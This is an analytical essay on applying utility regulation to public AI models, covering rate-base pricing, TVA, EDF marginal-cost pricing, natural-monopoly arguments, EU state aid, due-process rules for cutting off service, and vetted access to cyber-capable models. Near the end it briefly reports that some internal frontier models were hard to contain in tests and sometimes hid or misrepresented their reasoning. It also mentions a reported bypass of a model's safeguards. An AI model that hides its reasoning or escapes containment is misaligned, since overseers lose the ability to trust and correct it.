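
American courts made the rate base very hard to calculate for nearly fifty years. From 1898 the Supreme Court required a return on the "fair value" of a company's property, which could include the cost of rebuilding it at current prices. The test was also circular, because a power station's value depends on the prices its owner may charge.

The Court abandoned this approach in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944). The Commission had ordered Hope to cut its wholesale gas prices by about $3.6 million a year. It allowed a 6.5 per cent return on a rate base of about $34 million, based on what the company had originally paid for its assets, less depreciation. Hope wanted a rate base of $66 million. The Court upheld the order, holding that prices should be judged by whether they are reasonable, not by the method used to set them. It said investors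 should earn about as much as they would from businesses with similar risks, and enough for the company to keep its credit and raise new capital.

That standard could justify high prices for a private AI company, since its investors take much larger risks than the owners of a water utility. A government can borrow more cheaply, but this is partly because taxpayers bear the risk that the model will fail.

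The formula also produces much higher annual charges for equipment with a short life. If a company spends $1 billion on equipment that lasts 30 years, depreciation is about $33 million a year. If it spends the same amount on AI chips that last five years, depreciation is $200 million a year. An 8 per cent return adds $80 million to each in the first year, so customers pay $113 million that year for the long-lived equipment and $280 million for the chips.

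Chips also lose value before they wear out. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, after two years a competitor could buy the same performance as the original $1 billion of chips for about $450 million, while the chips would still be on the original buyer's books at $600 million. Hope wanted its rate base to reflect current prices because building costs had risen. With chip costs falling, it would be an AI operator's customers who wanted this. Writing off the chips over three years would bring their book value closer to their market value but raise customers' prices at the start.

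### Overinvestment and price caps

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that the formula can reward a company for spending too much on equipment. Suppose a company can raise money at 6 per cent and the commission permits a return of 8 per cent. Each $100 million added to the rate base earns shareholders $2 million a year more than the company pays to raise it. The company earns no margin on wages or fuel, so it may buy an expensive machine when hiring more workers would cost less. Later studies disagreed about how much this happened. Commissions can refuse to let a company charge customers for imprudent investments.

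An AI operator under this rule would have a reason to buy chips even when renting computing power would cost less, because the rent would count as an operating cost. It might also train its own model when a free one would do. Commissioners would struggle to prove that a training run was imprudent, since researchers often cannot predict which runs will succeed. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, add that a regulator may not know an AI company's true costs. Too high a return leads to overinvestment, while political pressure for low prices can reduce investment or quality.

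The main alternative is a price cap, which the economist Stephen Littlechild proposed for British Telecom in 1983 and which Britain later applied to electricity networks. Each year the company may raise its prices by the rate of inflation minus X, a percentage that reflects expected efficiency gains. If inflation is 4 per cent and X is 3, prices can rise by 1 per cent. The company keeps any further savings until the regulator resets the cap several years later, so it profits from cutting waste but also from cutting quality. Regulators therefore combine caps with service standards. A cap on an AI operator's price per token would need a quality test too, because few users would notice a switch to a smaller model.

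### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop a poor river basin in the American South, using dams to control floods, improve navigation and generate power. TVA now supplies about ten million people, mostly through local distributors owned by cities or by their customers. Its board sets prices and must by law collect enough to cover running costs, debt and payments to states in place of taxes, while keeping prices "as low as are feasible". This is close to the cost-of-service formula, but without a profit for shareholders.

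Having no shareholders did not stop the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) from overinvesting. In the 1960s and 1970s it planned 17 nuclear reactors to meet growth in demand that largely failed to appear, and it finished seven. Its customers paid for much of the abandoned work through their bills. A ministry that wants a national AI model for prestige could make the same mistake with data centres, and the equipment would lose value much faster than reactors do.

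The 1933 Act required TVA to give preference to states, counties, cities and non-profit cooperatives when it sold power. These bodies resold the power to local people, and TVA controlled their prices by contract. The preference therefore lowered household bills as well as the costs of local government. An AI operator could give libraries and schools priority access to its capacity for similar reasons. The argument is weaker when a ministry's own application competes with a private one, as the appointment assistant does in the railway example.

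Franklin Roosevelt also wanted public power to serve as a "yardstick" against which people could judge private companies' prices. The Tennessee Valley Authority's first household tariff started at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and fell to 0.4 cents for heavy use, when the national average was over 5 cents. Households used far more electricity at the lower prices, and nearby private companies cut their prices too.

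Those companies complained that the comparison was unfair. TVA charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation, borrowed cheaply and paid no federal income tax. A state could distort an AI yardstick more easily, by putting the cost of training in a research budget and charging users only for computing. Sanders and Schneier hope that a public model will be a baseline for private ones. This requires published accounts, which should include the grants and cheap loans that a private supplier would not receive.

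In a classic 1971 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman compared public and private American power companies. He found that the public ones generally charged less, distinguished less between types of customer, and set prices that followed the cost of serving each group less closely. Peltzman expected this because managers who depend on voters have reason to keep prices low and avoid offending any large group. Tax exemptions and cheap loans explain part of the price difference, so the lower prices do not prove that public companies are more efficient.

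Costs also depend on the task. In 2005, the economist John Kwoka found that private companies were cheaper at generating power, while public ones were cheaper at distributing it. If AI resembles electricity in this respect, a state may do best to buy computing from private firms and provide the service to users itself, though that is a lot to infer from a study of electricity.

In 1959 Congress let TVA raise money by selling bonds and, in return, confined its sales to roughly the area it had served in 1957. A 1992 law protects TVA in turn by barring regulators from making it carry a competitor's power to customers inside that area. A territorial limit would make little sense for a model that people reach over the internet, so a legislature that wanted to contain a public AI service would have to limit who could use it, for example to residents, public bodies and small businesses.

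### Marginal-cost pricing at Électricité de France

France nationalised most of its power industry in 1946 and created Électricité de France (EDF). Marcel Boiteux, an economist who joined in 1949 and later ran the company, wanted its prices to reflect marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. When the price is above marginal cost, customers forgo some power that they value at more than it costs to supply, and when it is below, they use some that they value at less.

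Marginal-cost pricing can leave an operator with a loss. Suppose an AI service has training and other fixed costs of $300 million a year, and running the model costs $1 per million tokens. If customers use 600 trillion tokens a year, the running cost is $600 million and the total is $900 million, or an average of $1.50 per million tokens. At a price of $1.50, a business with a task worth $1.20 per million tokens will not use the model, although serving it would cost only $1. Cutting the price to $1 would make the model worth using for that task but leave the operator with an annual deficit of $300 million. These sums are modest by the industry's standards. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

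The economist Harold Hotelling argued in 1938 that taxes should cover such deficits. In 1946 Ronald Coase objected that this makes people who do not use a service pay for those who do. Tax funding also prevents anyone from finding out whether customers value the service enough to cover its whole cost. Coase preferred a two-part tariff, in which customers pay a fixed fee plus a low price for each unit. If the AI service has 10 million users, a yearly fee of $30 raises the missing $300 million, and each additional million tokens still costs $1.

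With the fee, someone who uses 1 million tokens a year would pay $31, compared with $1.50 at the average-cost price. Only those who use more than 60 million tokens a year would pay less. Some light users would leave, so the fee for everyone else would have to rise.

An optional tariff can avoid this. Suppose half the users use 20 million tokens a year and the other half use 100 million. The operator lets everyone choose between paying $1.50 per million tokens with no fee and paying $1 per million with a yearly fee of $50. Light users choose the first plan and pay $30, of which $10 goes towards the fixed costs. Heavy users pay $150 under either plan, but they have reason to choose the second because extra tokens are cheaper. Each of them contributes $50. Together the two groups contribute $300 million, and nobody pays more than at the average-cost price. The operator would have to stop light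 users from sharing one heavy user's account.

### Peak prices and markups

Boiteux's most influential work at EDF was about the timing of demand. A power company needs enough capacity for the coldest winter evening, and much of it stands idle on a summer night. From the late 1950s EDF offered its large customers a "green tariff", with prices that varied by season and hour. Customers who used power at the peak paid for the capacity this required, while those who used it at other times paid little more than the cost of fuel.

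In the AI example, suppose 40 cents of the $1 running cost per million tokens pays for chips, and the operator has to buy enough chips for its busiest hours. The chips cost $240 million a year. If 200 trillion of the 600 trillion tokens fall in those hours, the operator can charge $1.80 per million at the peak and 60 cents at other times. This raises the same $600 million and gives customers who can wait a reason to do so. If too many of them move to off-peak hours, those hours become the new peak, and the operator has to spread the cost of the chips across both periods.

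Peak prices do not pay for training, because a model costs the same to train whenever people use it. Boiteux tackled the remaining deficit in a 1956 paper on public monopolies that have to balance their budgets. He reached the same kind of rule that the mathematician Frank Ramsey had found for taxes in 1927. Economists now call it Ramsey–Boiteux pricing:

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = k ÷ elasticity of demand

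Elasticity measures how strongly customers react to price. If it is 0.5, a 10 per cent price increase reduces use by about 5 per cent. The operator chooses k, which is the same for all groups, so that the markups just cover the fixed costs. Groups that react least pay the largest markups, because raising their prices reduces use the least.

Suppose businesses have an elasticity of 0.5 and households one of 1.5, and each group buys 300 trillion tokens at the final prices. To raise $300 million, the operator would charge businesses about $1.82 per million tokens and households about $1.18.

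Charging higher markups to customers who react less to price wastes the least value for a given budget, but it can be unfair because these customers often cannot do without the service. A blind user who relies on the model to read her post, for example, would face a high markup. The rule also conflicts with the railway principle that a difference in cost is the safest reason for charging similar customers different prices. A public operator should probably not use it without permission from the legislature, which could exempt groups such as disabled users.

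French governments repeatedly held EDF's prices down, often to restrain inflation, instead of leaving them to economists. In 2022 the government limited increases in household bills and made EDF sell more of its nuclear power cheaply to competing suppliers. EDF lost €17.9 billion that year, mainly because many of its reactors were out of service, but the government's measures increased the loss. Ministers who promise a cheap or free AI model can cause similar damage unless they also give the operator the money to run it.

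### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Regulators developed these methods for companies whose customers could not leave. Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that AI might come to resemble such industries, because training a model costs a lot and answering one more question costs little. The average cost per answer therefore falls as use grows, and one company could serve everyone more cheaply than two. Vipra and Korinek agreed in 2023 that the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, but they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. They thought regulators might eventually have to treat the leading developers like public utilities, with rules on prices, quality and access.

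The market soon became more competitive. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an update by the same two economists, reports that 16 laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead a year earlier. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers said prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

Korinek and Vipra still saw risks. According to a summary of their paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, although the market is also growing. The summary also describes an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the company with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster, leaving competitors further behind.

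In 2024, Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk of RAND, an American policy institute, broke the question into tests of economies of scale and scope, sunk costs, network effects and whether the products are interchangeable. AI clearly has economies of scale, and it has economies of scope because one model can serve both lawyers and programmers. Much of the cost is also sunk, since a developer can resell its chips but not a failed training run. Network effects seem weaker because a model, unlike a social network, is useful even if it has only one user.

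Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training is expensive but argue that this does not protect a leader for long. If the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, they argue, a competitor could have waited a few years, built a second line for a fraction of the price and undercut the first. Their main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose V3 model outperformed GPT-4 after a final training run that cost just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. They acknowledge that the lower figure excludes the research behind the run, but later developers can copy much of that research. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, likewise observes that a capability usually becomes cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it.

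Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data gives the leading developer a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers, so good problems matter more than a large collection of conversations. They also argue that if a developer spends $1 billion on training and earns more than $10 billion a year, the market is large enough for others to do the same.

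Their argument works best for tasks that last year's model can already do. A copy that arrives six months later may be good enough to explain a tax form, but not to find a software flaw before an attacker does. Older capabilities are also getting cheaper, while Epoch AI's figures show the cost of training frontier models rising 3.5-fold a year.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* supports both sides. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Eight of them now offer the best quality available at some price point, compared with two companies three years earlier, and few models stay in that position for more than a few months. However, the market remains highly oligopolistic, and the markets that supply it are even more concentrated. In 2023 Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip,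 and three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud market.

The case for utility-style price control is therefore weak for ordinary models, because customers have many alternatives. It is unsettled for frontier models and looks stronger for chips and cloud computing. Goldstein and Salib would leave AI prices alone for now, because they think some market power encourages companies to innovate. *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (2025) gives their position limited theoretical support. It concludes that a regulator who cannot pay subsidies may do best to leave even a monopolist alone when demand responds little to price or costs are likely to be high. A government could still provide a public model, but it will usually need a different reason from the one that justified regulating power companies, such as giving poorer residents access to a service they could not otherwise afford.

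A public operator facing competition also cannot rely on large markups to cover training costs, just as it cannot rely on a postal-style cross-subsidy. The customers who stay will be those who cannot easily switch, and Ramsey–Boiteux pricing would charge them the most.

### Tariffs that lag behind falling costs

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a PhD-level science exam, on which the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents per question in under 18 months. The paper calculates that AI is getting cheaper 54 times faster than electricity did in the century up to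 1973.

A traditional price review is too slow for costs that fall this quickly. Suppose a regulator uses last year's costs, spends a year on hearings and then approves a price of $1.50 per million tokens. If the cost of the same quality has fallen 13-fold a year for those two years, a new supplier can match the service for less than one cent per million tokens, so the approved price is about 170 times too high on the day it takes effect. Customers who can switch will leave, and the operator will have to recover its old costs from those who remain.

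Other measures show slower declines. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of model prices fell by nearly 80 per cent, or about fivefold, between January 2024 and April 2026. The index covers the whole market, whereas Roodman tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Even on the OECD's figures, a price based on costs two years old would be several times too high. Some of the decline may be temporary. Korinek and Vipra noted signs that companies were selling answers below cost, which they cannot do indefinitely.

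This uncertainty makes a price cap nearly as difficult. Roodman's estimate implies an X of about 92 per cent a year, while the OECD's index implies only about 50 per cent. If the regulator sets X at 50 per cent and costs fall by 92 per cent, a price that started at $1.50 drops to 75 cents after a year, although the service costs less than 12 cents to supply. If the regulator makes the opposite mistake, the operator has to sell a service that costs 75 cents for only 12 cents, and will probably cut quality. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye also find that the cost of a newly reached performance level falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first, but by only 32 per cent a quarter two years later.

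As a partial solution, many electricity regulators let companies adjust prices automatically when fuel costs change, without waiting for a full review. A public AI operator could similarly reset its price every quarter, based on what private suppliers charge for models that pass the same published tests. If its costs exceeded that price, the treasury would have to cover the difference, and legislators would see how much more the public model cost.

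The OECD points out that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use so many tokens that the total cost of using AI may rise even as each token gets cheaper. A government budgeting for a free service such as South Korea's therefore has to forecast how much people will use it as well as what each answer will cost.

### When the state undercuts private firms

Private suppliers object that they cannot compete with an operator that taxpayers support. In the worked example, a public operator that charges $1 per million tokens covers the cost of serving an extra customer. A private company with the same costs needs an average of $1.50 to stay in business. It would lose its customers even though it is just as efficient, so the price that makes the best use of an existing model can discourage companies from building new ones.

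American power companies made this complaint about TVA, but in *Tennessee Electric Power Co. v. TVA* (1939) the Supreme Court held that they had no legal right to be free from competition and so could not challenge TVA's programme. That year the Tennessee company's owners sold its electricity business to TVA and local public bodies for about $78 million.

A public model would probably harm private companies less than TVA did, at least at the cheaper end of the market. Private AI companies already sell close to running cost and use investors' money to cover their losses, and anyone can download some capable models for free. Small domestic developers without rich investors or public grants are most at risk. A free national service could take their customers in the one market where they had an advantage, which might be answering questions in the national language.

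European Union law gives competitors more protection. Article 107 of the EU's main treaty generally prohibits state aid that favours particular businesses, threatens competition and affects trade between member states. The ban covers aid to public companies as well as private ones. In 2015 the European Commission ordered EDF to repay about €1.4 billion from a 1997 tax exemption, and the EU courts later upheld the order. The Commission asked whether a private investor in the state's position would have invested on the same terms.

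EU law does allow governments to pay for public services. In the *Altmark* case (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that such payments are not state aid if they meet four conditions:

- The law or contract clearly defines the company's public service duties.
- The government sets the method for calculating the payment in advance.
- The payment covers no more than the cost of those duties and a reasonable profit.
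- The government chooses the company through a competitive tender, or bases the payment on the costs of a typical, well-run company.

A member state that hired a company to run a free AI service could meet these conditions, but it would have to define the company's duties more precisely than "AI for everyone". A ministry that ran the model itself might argue that a free service is not an economic activity and so falls outside the rules, as the EU courts have accepted for public schools. The argument would be weaker for AI because the ministry would compete with dozens of companies that sell the same thing, which schools usually do not. It would be weaker still if the ministry also charged businesses for access. The treaty also permits social aid to individual consumers if it does not discriminate based on a product's origin. Monthly credits for low-income residents could qualify, but only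 if people could spend them on foreign models too.

Falling prices make the rule against overpayment harder to follow. If a government agrees in January to pay a contractor $1.50 per million tokens for three years, the payment could be many times the contractor's costs by the following January. The method for calculating the payment can be set in advance without fixing the price, so the contract could link the payment to current market prices for models that pass the same tests.

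## Municipal utilities: refusing or cutting off a customer

American law gives customers more protection when a government-owned supplier cuts them off than when a private one does. This difference comes from two Supreme Court cases in the 1970s about households that lost their electricity, and it would affect anyone who lost access to a government-provided AI model.

### A private company in York

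Catherine Jackson of York, Pennsylvania, bought electricity from Metropolitan Edison, a private company under extensive state regulation. In 1970 the company closed her account over payments it said she owed. It then supplied the house under the name of another occupant, James Dodson, who moved out in August 1971. The power stayed on and nobody paid for it, though Jackson said no bills came. In early October an employee told her someone had tampered with the meter. She denied knowing about it and asked the company to put the account in the name of Robert Jackson, who turned out to be her 12-year-old son. Four days later, the company disconnected her without further notice.

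Jackson sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take anyone's property without "due process of law", usually meaning notice and a chance to be heard. The amendment does not bind private parties, so she had to show that the cut-off was in effect an act of the state. The US Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Company* (1974).

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, asked whether there was a "sufficiently close nexus" between the state and the cut-off itself. Links between the state and the company, even detailed regulation and a monopoly, were not enough. Supplying electricity, unlike running elections, was not a power that only governments had traditionally held. Jackson's best evidence was the company's tariff, which allowed it to disconnect people for non-payment after reasonable notice. The state commission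 had let the tariff take effect, but it had never considered that provision or ordered the company to use it.

*Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints parts of the dissents. William O. Douglas objected that the majority had dismissed each of the company's links to the state separately when it should have weighed them together. Thurgood Marshall saw little value in protecting a private company's freedom of choice when it was "the only electric company in town". He also warned that the majority's reasoning would also apply to a company that refused to serve Black people or welfare recipients.

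*Jackson*, like the 2019 ruling on public access television, would probably protect a contractor that runs a public AI model, at least if the ministry had only approved its terms of use. The link to the state would be much stronger if the ministry had ordered a user's suspension.

### A city utility in Memphis

Willie and Mary Craft bought a house in Memphis, Tennessee, in 1972. It had once been a duplex and still had two sets of gas and electric meters. The city's utility began sending them two bills a month, one addressed to a "Willie C. Craft". They paid a contractor to combine the meters, but he did the job badly and the double bills continued. Within about a year, the utility cut them off five times for non-payment.

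Mary Craft missed work several times to visit the utility's offices and never got a satisfactory explanation. The utility had staff who could correct a bill, but its final notices told customers only to pay by a certain date or lose their service. It had handled 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973 without ever sending customers instructions for disputing a bill.

The Crafts won 6–3 at the US Supreme Court in *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). Because the utility was a division of the city, it no longer disputed that it was a state actor. The justices still had to decide whether the Crafts had lost any property, since they did not own the city's electricity. Tennessee law allowed a utility to stop service only for a good reason, such as a customer's failure to pay a correct bill. This gave customers a legitimate claim to continued service, which the Court treated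 as property.

Users of a public AI model would have a similar claim only if the law limited the reasons for closing an account. If the operator could close any account at will, a court might well find that the user had no interest that due process protects. A statute that restricted closures to reasons on a published list would greatly strengthen users' claims.

### How much procedure is due

To decide what the Memphis utility owed its customers, the Court used a test from the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled, and stopped the payments. He argued that they should have held a hearing first. The Court weighed three things:

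- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's own interest, including the cost and trouble of the safeguards

Eldridge lost. He could get full back pay if he won a later hearing, and his benefits did not depend on financial need. The decision to end them was based mostly on doctors' reports, which officials could assess on paper, and he had already had a chance to see the evidence and reply in writing. The Court admitted that a final decision could take more than a year, which seems a long time for a disabled worker to go without the money.

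The same test favoured the Crafts. A later refund could not make up for a week without heating. Utilities relied on computers that made billing errors, and in New York about 16 per cent of the complaints investigated by the state commission led to an adjustment for the customer. A short meeting would cost little, and the utility already waited at least 30 days between sending a bill and cutting anyone off. Before disconnecting customers, the utility therefore had to tell them how to dispute a bill and let them meet an employee with the power to correct it. The Court left open whether customers could also demand an impartial decision maker or written reasons.

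Mary Craft complained repeatedly about her bill but could not find anyone with authority to help. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought that a homeowner hardly needed to be told how to complain about a bill. He also thought the Crafts could have paid and claimed a refund, but the majority pointed out that many people cannot afford to pay a wrong bill first.

### The old grounds for refusal

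A 1913 Tennessee case, which the US Supreme Court quoted in *Craft*, required utilities to serve all inhabitants alike "without denial, except for good and sufficient cause". Four such causes have recurred across the older industries.

**Lack of capacity.** During the gas shortages of the 1970s, many American gas companies refused new connections under rules that state commissions had approved. The rules sorted customers by category, so a company could not connect only its friends. A state that rations computing would need similar rules.

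**Non-payment.** A utility could cut off a customer who did not pay for the service, but courts generally did not let it threaten disconnection to collect unrelated debts or a previous occupant's debts. In Tennessee, a customer who honestly disputed part of a bill could pay the rest and stay connected. Suppose a charity gets a $4,000 bill for AI use and says that $3,000 came from an outage that made its software resend the same requests. Under the Tennessee rule, it could pay the other $1,000 and keep its account until someone had checked the records.

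Safety rules sort hazardous cargo into classes and prescribe the container, label and paperwork for each. If the shipper follows these rules, an American railway normally has to accept the load. In 2009 the federal railway regulator told Union Pacific that it had to quote prices for carrying chlorine, a poisonous gas, on long routes where the company did not want to carry it.

**Unlawful purpose.** Under the federal Wire Act of 1961, a telephone company must disconnect a line when a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that the line is used for illegal gambling. The company must first give the subscriber reasonable notice, and the subscriber can ask a court to restore the line. The company does not have to judge the accusation itself, but an AI operator usually does, because its own software finds the suspicious request and its own staff decide what the request means.

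Each ground was a general condition that customers could look up, usually in the tariff or the law. Publishing a rule was not enough, however. A state court refused to let one Tennessee utility force payment of a disputed charge by citing its rule that customers must pay whether or not a bill arrived. A public AI operator should not be able to satisfy the duty by publishing a clause that lets it close any account for any reason, because customers would have no condition to comply with.

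### From one refusal to a ban

A power company has few options short of disconnecting a house. An AI operator can decline a single request, switch off one function, suspend the account, or ban the person from opening another. These differ greatly in how much the user loses, so by the *Mathews* test they call for different procedures. One possible scheme is:

| Measure | Notice | Reasons | Appeal |
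|---|---|---|---|
| Declining one request | On screen, at once | The published rule | A button to ask for another check |
| Limiting a function | In advance, unless urgent | The rule and the requests that broke it | An employee who can restore the function within two days |
| Suspending an account | In advance, unless urgent | The same, with a summary of the evidence | Human review within a day, then an outside body |
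| Banning a person | At least two weeks in advance | Written findings | A hearing by an outside body before the ban starts, then the courts |

A government could not follow full procedure for every request its model declines. If 50 million residents each ask ten questions a day and the model declines one in a thousand, it declines 500,000 requests daily. An auditor can check a sample instead. Users do need to know when the model has refused, because they can't challenge a refusal hidden in a vague or deliberately weakened answer.

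A suspension should cover only the functions the user has misused. Someone suspected of writing fraudulent emails could lose access to bulk requests but still ask about a hospital letter. Suspended users should also be able to retrieve their saved work. Anthropic, for example, lets people download their data after it bans their accounts.

A ban is the most serious measure because it also applies to any new account the person opens. Utilities that cut people off for non-payment normally had to reconnect them once they had paid, and a ban from a public model should likewise have an end date or a condition the person can meet. Permanent exclusion from the whole service would be hard to justify when the operator could withhold only the dangerous function.

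### A suspended security researcher

Suppose a hospital hires a researcher to test its appointment system. She pastes some of its code into the state's model and asks whether an outsider could exploit a flaw. An automated filter flags the exchange, and the operator suspends her account that evening.

Mistakes like this are likely even with a good filter, because attackers are rare. Suppose the service has 10 million users a month, and 1,000 of them are planning attacks. The filter catches 95 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. It flags 950 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If the service suspends everyone flagged, more than nine in ten suspensions are mistaken.

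Private companies publish too little to show how often this happens. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. In that earlier period the company received about 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The reversals are a poor measure of error because people appealed only about one ban in 28. Many of the other accounts probably belonged to spammers, but some users may have given up or never found the appeal form. A public operator could avoid relying on appeals by asking outside reviewers to examine 1,000 suspensions chosen at random. If they found 80 mistakes, the error rate would be about 8 per cent.

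Some users of private models describe experiences much like Mary Craft's. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter reports losing an account after pasting in the résumés of security specialists. The company rejected the appeal in what looked like a form letter, though the post gives only the recruiter's side. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked about appeals that the company had denied without explanation. Someone who appeared to be from OpenAI's support staff replied that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts.

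The *Mathews* factors favour quick human review of the researcher's case. She could lose a contract, but she can probably use a private model in the meantime, so her loss is smaller than that of a family without heating. The risk of error is high. The government has a strong interest in stopping a real attacker at once, which can justify acting before it hears from her. That interest is limited to security work, so the operator could block such work immediately and leave the rest of her account open.

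The operator would then tell her which rule the filter had applied and which exchange had triggered it, so she could answer the accusation without learning how the filter works. She could send the hospital's written permission to a reviewer who could restore access, and the operator would record the approval so that the next day's work did not trigger the same suspension. If the reviewer still refused, she could take the written reasons to an outside body. If each review took 15 minutes, 11,000 flags a month would require about 17 full-time staff, a small expense for a national service.

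### Models for approved users only

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI offered some of their strongest models for security work only to users they had approved. Anthropic started in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws, which helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them. Fortune (2026) reports that the partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, plus roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. About 150 others joined in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also required each newcomer to meet security requirements, but the announcement did not list them.

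A later version is available to vetted security teams and life scientists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the company sells to the public with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. The restriction therefore applies to particular functions, and ordinary users can still use the rest of the model.

The conditions for security work have become much more specific. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels:

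- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and a description of their work, and may have to take a live selfie. The target for a decision is two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. One route for a small firm requires a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
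- **Specialized Access** covers tests of the most critical systems, such as power grids and flight operating systems. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no deadline.

OpenAI similarly offers the ordinary GPT-5.5 for general use, a version with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work, with stronger checks on users and accounts. Verification can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon.

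These conditions are more like a utility's tariff than April's hand-picked partnerships were, but they still fall short of one because an applicant who has the listed evidence is not guaranteed approval. Anthropic also reserves "sole discretion" to narrow or withdraw access when it sees a violation of its policies. People on its free plan cannot apply. A public operator would have to let non-subscribers apply, since an independent researcher may have the right skills but no money for a subscription.

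Identity checks exclude some people by mistake, such as those whose documents have expired or carry a former name. A check that wrongly rejected 2 per cent of people would shut out a million users if it applied to a whole service with 50 million. If it applied only to 20,000 applicants for security functions, it would wrongly reject 400, few enough for staff to look at each case. Where a check must apply more widely, people need time to complete it. OpenAI, for instance, gives customers in Italy 60 days to verify their age before it disables their accounts.

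### Can a duty to serve cover dangerous capabilities?

The argument against universal access is that a large population will include some people who would use a model to do serious harm. If one person in a million would use it to attack a water system, a country of 50 million has 50 such people. A duty to give everyone every capability would equip all 50, and no appeal procedure could undo a successful attack. A dishonest electricity customer might steal power or start a fire, but could hardly use the supply to poison a city.

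Utilities have never promised every customer everything they could supply. A household cannot demand electricity at 11,000 volts, but a factory with approved equipment and qualified staff can. Gas companies refuse to connect a building until its pipes have passed a safety test. The published conditions for service can be stricter where the service is more dangerous. A state that runs an AI model could give every resident its ordinary functions and open the restricted ones to anyone with the listed qualifications. It would have to apply the same standard to a small clinic's security team as to a large bank's, and give reasons when it refused access.

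This answers the worry about malicious users fairly well if the qualifications are real evidence of skill and good purpose, not just a way to keep out newcomers. It does not help if the developers cannot control the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described internal models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release them. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it.

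A public operator should have no duty to supply a model that won't follow its user's instructions, even to a researcher whose certificate can show that she is trustworthy. A railway would likewise have good reason to refuse chlorine from even the most careful shipper if no tank car could hold it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the danger would also remain if only officials used the public operator's model.

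Governments could also abuse a safety exception. A ministry might call a model too dangerous for residents while its own tax investigators used it. If the law made public bodies meet the same published conditions as everyone else, officials could not keep a capability for themselves merely by declaring it unsafe.

A safety cut-off can be abrupt. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes a letter that cited national security without giving details. The company understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and it considered the evidence minor. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent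 process set out in a statute. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in asking for such a process, but the point is sound. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Individual appeals would have done little against an order that affected everyone. A law on public models could instead make emergency orders expire after, say, ten days unless officials gave written evidence to an independent reviewer. Longer restrictions need review dates too, because a capability does not stay exceptional for long. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By mid-June it had released Fable 5, which was meant to bring capabilities of that level to the public with safeguards. By the next spring, a qualification that made sense in April could be keeping residents from something any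 private supplier would sell them.

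## Public libraries and broadcasters: when the state chooses the content

A state-run model generates its own answers, so public libraries and broadcasters are closer precedents for its content than carriers are. Libraries and broadcasters spend public money on content, cannot include everything, and depend on politicians who may dislike some of their choices.

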